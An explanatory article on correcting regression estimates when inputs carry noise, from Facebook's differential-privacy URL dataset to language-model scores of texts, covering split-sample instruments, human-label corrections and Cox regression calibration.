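In February 2020 Facebook gave researchers data on the links its users had seen and shared, after adding random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. Since then, social scientists have also begun to use language models' measurements, such as scores for the mood of news stories, as inputs in regressions. Both practices produce noisy inputs. Analysts can correct for the privacy noise directly because they know its distribution, but they don't know the distribution of a language model's errors and need another source of information about them.

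### Noise with a published distribution

*Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) breaks down how many people saw each link and how many reacted to it by month, country, age and gender. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), the links first collected were shared between January 2017 and August 2019. The dataset contains over 40 trillion numbers.

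The noise provides differential privacy. Facebook (2020) quotes a definition from Harvard's Privacy Tools Project that requires any released result to be almost as likely with one person's information in the data as without it. For example, suppose the true click count in one cell of the table is 101 with a particular click and 100 without it, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10. A released count of 105 is then only about 5% more likely if the click is included, so it is very weak evidence of whether that click occurred.

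This calculation already assumes everybody knows the standard deviation. The secret random draw in each cell provides the protection, so publishing the distribution does not weaken it. An analyst who knows the noise has variance 100 can subtract 100 from the variance of a million released counts, but still cannot tell how much of any one count is noise. By contrast, an outsider who knew the owner's constants in Grana's garbling function could undo the bias in the parameters the owner wanted to hide.

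Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* says that ignoring the noise added for privacy is usually a mistake, since it can shrink estimates, exaggerate them or reverse their signs. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, adapted the classical corrections for measurement error to a dataset as large as URL Shares. When fitting a straight line, the correction is to subtract the published noise variance from the variance of the recorded input.

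Correcting the bias widens the confidence interval. The next table gives the slopes and standard errors for 10,000 data points, assuming a true slope of 2, normal true inputs and output noise, each with variance 1, and normal privacy noise.

| Variance of the privacy noise | Uncorrected slope | Its standard error | Standard error of the corrected slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
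| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.122 |

When the noise has variance 1, the corrected slope has three times the standard error of the uncorrected one, and it would need 14 times as many points to match the precision of clean data. Dividing by a known attenuation factor of 0.5 would only double the standard error. The rest of the increase occurs because the analyst knows the noise variance but has to estimate the variance of the true inputs. In the last row, the uncorrected slope has the smallest standard error in the table but is the furthest from the true slope.

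Summing cells sometimes reduces the bias. If a link's true count is the same in all twelve months of a year, summing the months multiplies the variance of true counts across links by 144 but the noise variance by only 12. If the true counts vary independently from month to month, summing multiplies both variances by 12 and does not reduce the bias.

Facebook's *Statistical modeling using svinfer* describes a free program that makes the correction for linear and logistic regressions. Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* points out that the release was censored as well as noised, which creates selection bias. For example, if a release leaves out links that hardly anybody shared, a study of why links spread will be missing most of the links that did not spread, and subtracting the noise variance does not correct for their absence.

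The privacy noise in the 2020 US census prompted a 2021 paper on causal inference with corrupted data. Its authors, Anish Agarwal and Rahul Singh, assume that a dataset has many inputs that mostly reflect a few underlying factors, as the incomes, rents and education levels of districts might. The other inputs then serve as rough repeated measurements of any given input, so the analyst can filter out much of the noise before running the regression. Their confidence intervals account for this filtering.

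### How a language model's errors differ

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) showed that regressions give biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals if researchers treat variables produced by AI as ordinary data. The bias can go in either direction because the errors may depend on any of the other variables in the regression. *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates* (Duan and Pelger, 2026) lists several causes of these errors. A language model may produce false information, perform poorly on some periods or languages, or have training data that covers events after the text was written.

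Here x is the true feature of a text, w is the model's score, and e is the output noise. We assume that x and e each have variance 1.

An AI model's errors can depend on the true value. For example, its scores w may be less extreme than the true values x, so that w = 0.5x. The scores then have half the spread of the true values, and the fitted slope is twice the true one.

**Errors that depend on another input.** Suppose a model rates speeches by women as more emotional than they are. Its rating is w = x + 0.5g, where x is the true level of emotion and g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If the outcome is y = 2x, then y = 2w − g. A regression of y on w and g gives the right slope for emotion but a coefficient of −1 for gender, which has no effect on y.

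The error in an AI model's score can depend on the outcome being studied. A model that scores old headlines may have been trained on data showing which shares later rose, and may therefore rate the news about them as better. Suppose the score is w = x + 0.5e, where x is the true tone of the headline, e is the error term in the regression of returns on x, and the two are uncorrelated with variance 1. If the true slope is zero, regressing returns on w gives a slope of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

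If an AI model's score for a text equals the average true value among texts with that score, the error is Berkson noise. This noise does not bias a straight-line fit if it is unrelated to the output noise and to any other inputs.

Classifiers that sort texts into categories cannot make classical errors, since a text whose true value is 1 can only be scored too low. The size of the bias depends on how common each category is, as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of the texts in each of two categories. If the categories are equally common, the estimated difference in outcomes between them shrinks to 80% of its true size. If one category contains only 10% of the texts, half of the texts that the classifier puts there belong in the other, and the estimated difference shrinks to 49%.

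*Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) reverses this shrinkage with matrices built from the misclassification probabilities and the true share of each category. The analyst has to know both, and misclassification must not depend on the outcome. In the paper's simulations, correcting the intercept as well was crucial.

### A model of the error

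Sometimes the way researchers build a variable determines the size of its noise. Suppose x is the share of a firm's conversations with investors that concern politics, and a researcher has a sample of C conversations. The recorded share then scatters around x with variance x(1 − x)/C. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, quote the resulting bias formula from Battaglia and colleagues. The fitted slope is too small by a fraction of about

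average of 1/C × average of x(1 − x) / var(x).

If the shares average 13% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and every firm has 100 conversations, this is (0.103/100)/0.01, or about 10%. The researcher can estimate every term, so one of Battaglia and colleagues' two methods estimates the bias and corrects both the slope and the confidence interval for it.

The confidence interval needs correcting even if the bias disappears as the number of firms, n, grows. If C grows in proportion to √n, the bias shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so ordinary confidence intervals stay off-centre. The same happens in one of Xie and Huo's cases of adversarial training.

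The other method treats the true shares as hidden variables and estimates them jointly with the regression. It chooses the parameters that make the counts and outcomes together most probable, so a firm's outcome also provides evidence about its true share. According to Canen and Enamorado, the method uses the data more efficiently if the assumed distributions are right, but it takes more computation.

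Christensen and Hansen (2026), in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, recommend corrections of this type because economists seldom have the extensive validation data that other methods need. However, the formula above accounts only for the noise from counting a limited number of conversations. If the classifier regularly mistakes talk of taxes for ordinary business, counting more conversations will not remove that error.

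### Similar texts as instruments

Canen and Enamorado avoid both a validation sample and a detailed model of the error. Their method takes an instrument from the dataset itself:

1. Split the texts at random into an analysis group and an instrument group.
2. For each text in the analysis group, find the most similar text in the instrument group, using each match only once.
3. Score both texts with the language model.
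4. Use the match's score as an instrument for the text's own score.

Similar texts have similar true values, so the match's score can serve as an instrument if the errors in the two scores are independent. A poor match weakens the instrument without biasing it. Only half of the texts enter the regression, but the researcher can swap the groups, repeat the procedure and average the two slopes.

This works even if a text's error depends on its own outcome, because its match has a different outcome. If the matches are imperfect, though, the text may affect the outcome only through the feature in the regression.

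Canen and Enamorado tested the method on artificial documents with a true slope of −2. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated slope over 500 simulations.

| Noise in the scores | Documents | Least squares | Split-sample instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Low | 50,000 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Medium | 50,000 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

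Adding documents did not improve the least squares estimates, which in some settings were only about half the true value. Canen and Enamorado write that their own estimates were often within 0.01 of the true value, but they must mean averages over many simulations, since the smallest error in the table is 0.09. With 5,000 documents and little noise, least squares was a better choice than their method.

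The method fails if the two scores share an error. Splitting the data does not remove a shared error because both groups contain it. When the simulation changed the scoring rule in the same random way for every document, with medium noise and 20,000 documents, the instrument's error was 0.92, compared with 1.01 for least squares.

Canen and Enamorado define the true value as a language model's average score for a given text, so the model's systematic mistakes are treated as part of the true value. If a model always scores sarcasm as praise, the method estimates the effect of praise with sarcasm included. It corrects only the part of the error that varies independently from text to text.

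**Gendered speech.** Canen and Enamorado reanalysed a study of 544,000 speeches in the sixteen German state parliaments between 1991 and 2020. The original researchers used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to measure how closely each speech resembled women's speeches. Speeches that scored higher drew fewer reactions, especially if a man gave them.

The instrument made most of these estimated effects larger. Canen and Enamorado report increases of 50 to 100% for most outcomes, but their detailed results are more mixed. The estimated effect on applause grew by 38%, from −0.100 to −0.138, and the effect on interjections grew by 33%, but the effect on whether there was any reaction hardly changed. The estimated difference between male and female speakers grew more, by 48% for applause and 65% for interjections.

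The increases for applause and interjections are several times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than measurement error could explain them. Both scores came from the same trained topic model, so any error in its topics remains. The matches also share subject matter, and a debate about the budget may provoke interjections for reasons unrelated to gendered language. The instrumented estimate of the language's effect would then include part of the effect of the subject.

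**Political risk in China.** The other reanalysis covered 418,480 exchanges between Chinese firms and investors. After the government launched an anti-poverty campaign in 2015, firms that had talked more about politics spent more on poverty relief. Using the instrument raised the estimated increase in spending for each extra percentage point of political talk from 1.6% to 2.1%. The standard error rose from 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the 0.5-point change in the estimate is smaller than the new standard error.

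Canen and Enamorado did not have the texts, so they matched firms by how often each firm discussed each political topic. They do not expect this to matter much, because similar topics imply similar texts. However, these frequencies came from the same classifier as the measure of political risk and contain its errors, so matching on them has the same weakness as Wald's grouping by recorded inputs.

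### Correcting with a sample of human labels

A validation sample can reveal errors that a model repeats on every run. Many researchers have people label some of the texts, report how often the model's scores match those labels, and then run the regression on the model's scores anyway. Duan and Pelger object that reporting the match rate does not change the bias in the estimate.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to replacing human participants with language models. It cites a comparison with 156 published studies, in which the models' responses reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

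The labels can instead become part of the estimate. For a straight line, the slope is cov(x, y)/var(x), and the researcher estimates the top of the fraction as

cov(w, y) in all texts + [cov(x, y) − cov(w, y)] in the labelled texts.

The bracket measures how much the model's errors distort the covariance. The same step corrects the variance, and the researcher does not have to know why the model made its errors. In the earlier example with a true slope of zero, cov(w, y) is 0.5 because the outcome influenced the scores. In the labelled texts, the labels have a covariance of 0 with y and the scores have a covariance of 0.5, so the corrected covariance is 0.

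Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, which covers averages, regression coefficients and many other quantities. Egami and colleagues' method relies on the researcher choosing which texts people label. If a text had a 5% chance of being chosen, the AI model's error on it counts 20 times, because it represents about 20 texts. Both methods need accurate human labels, and the choice of texts must not depend on anything the weights ignore.

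An unbiased correction can still be less precise than using the labels alone, because the corrected estimate varies greatly from sample to sample if the model's scores are poor. Duan and Pelger simulated 5,000 texts, 5% of them labeled, and three models of varying quality. Weighting the three models equally gave confidence intervals about three times as wide as those from the labels alone.

They therefore choose a weight for each combination of model and prompt, and shrink all the weights towards zero if none of the models is useful. They also label more of the texts on which the models disagree. In two of three simulated settings, this made the intervals about 30% shorter than those from the labels alone, and close to 95% of them contained the true value. In the third setting, where the models failed mainly on extreme texts, only 88% did. Intervals from regressions on the uncorrected scores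 almost never contained the true value.

**News and stock returns.** Duan and Pelger then asked whether good news about a company predicts a higher return on its shares the following month. They scored 259,970 headlines from 2009 to 2020 with four small or older OpenAI models, using three prompts for each model.

| Estimate | Effect of positive news on the next month's return, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
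|---|---|---|
| Twelve uncorrected regressions | 0.08 to 0.23 | varies |
| Average of the twelve scores, uncorrected | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Human labels alone | 0.56 | −0.03 to 1.15 |
| Scores corrected with the labels | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |

The models classified 75 to 86% of the labelled headlines correctly, but the highest uncorrected estimate was almost three times the lowest. Combining the models' classifications with labels for 5% of the data gave an interval half as long as the labels alone did. Duan and Pelger conclude that the uncorrected average understates the effect by about 40%, but their corrected interval is wide enough to contain all twelve uncorrected estimates.

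Human labels also contain errors, but the correction method treats them as the truth. If the true values have variance 1 and the labels add independent noise of variance 0.25, the corrected slope converges to 80% of the true slope. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* proposes having another person label the same texts independently and using those labels as an instrument. This does not help if the people and the model share a bias. Duan and Pelger give the example of people and models that both know what happened later.

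### When the labels stay with the data vendor

Medical researchers often buy data that a company has extracted from patients' records with AI. The company checks a sample by hand, but gives the researchers only summary statistics of the results. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) shows which statistics the researchers need to correct a Cox model, the standard model for the time until an event such as death, for extraction errors.

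The Cox model concerns the hazard, which is the rate of events among patients who have not yet had one. It sets the hazard at time t to

h(t) × exp(β·x),

where h(t) is the hazard for a patient whose inputs are all zero. The correction is a form of regression calibration:

1. In the validation sample, the vendor regresses each true input on all the extracted inputs. The slopes form a matrix B, and the average true inputs at w are a + Bw, where a is a list of constants.
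2. Putting this average into the model gives exp(β·a) × exp(β·Bw). The first factor is the same for every patient and cancels out of the fit.
3. An ordinary Cox fit on the extracted inputs therefore estimates approximately Bᵀβ.
4. The researcher multiplies the fitted coefficients by the inverse of Bᵀ.

With one input, a fitted coefficient of 0.48 and B = 0.8, the corrected coefficient is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60. A one-unit increase in the input then raises the hazard by 82%, not 62%.

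As in logistic regression, this calibration is only approximate. It also requires that the average true inputs be a linear function of the extracted inputs, and that the extraction errors not depend on the outcome once the true inputs are known.

Sondhi simulated 1,500 patients and a validation sample of 300. One hidden factor affected the errors in all four inputs.

| Input | True coefficient | Bias before correction | Bias after correction | Intervals containing the truth, before and after |
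|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.60 | −0.114 | −0.029 | 4%, 98% |
| Continuous | −0.40 | −0.008 | 0.020 | 94%, 99% |
| Yes or no | 0.50 | −0.256 | −0.015 | 4%, 94% |
| Yes or no | −0.35 | 0.121 | 0.012 | 50%, 95% |

The corrected intervals account for uncertainty in B, which requires two more matrices from the vendor. Treating B as exact reduced coverage to between 82% and 92%. In another simulation, the average true inputs were not a linear function of the extracted ones. Even when the departure from linearity was mild, only about 88% of the intervals for the yes-or-no inputs contained the true coefficient.

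Vendors usually report accuracy figures such as sensitivity and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that the AI gets right. Sondhi points out that these figures alone do not determine B. For the earlier classifier with 90% accuracy in both categories, B is 0.80 if the categories are equally common and 0.49 if one contains a tenth of the cases. A vendor's B may therefore be wrong for a study whose patients differ from those in the validation sample.

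The assumption about the outcome matters just as much. The next table shows the results of applying the corrections to a straight line with a true slope of 1 and unlimited data. The true inputs and the output noise each have variance 1.

| Error in the AI's scores | Least squares | Split-sample instrument | Dividing by B | Correcting the covariance and variance with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
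| Independent noise of variance 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same noise, but identical for similar texts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores with half the true spread | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the output noise leaks into the score | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, dividing by B makes the estimate worse by enlarging a slope that is already too high. The vendor compares the scores only with the true inputs, so the leaked outcome is counted in B as ordinary noise. The last column is correct in every row because the labelled sample also contains the outcomes, which a vendor may not have.

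Sondhi's correction also assumes that the times and the events themselves are accurate. If the AI records events that never happened, the coefficients shrink towards zero, while events missed at random only reduce precision. The method does not cover studies that select patients using an extracted variable, such as a trial of everyone the AI identified as having a certain mutation. Some of those patients do not have the mutation, and correcting the coefficients does not remove them from the sample.
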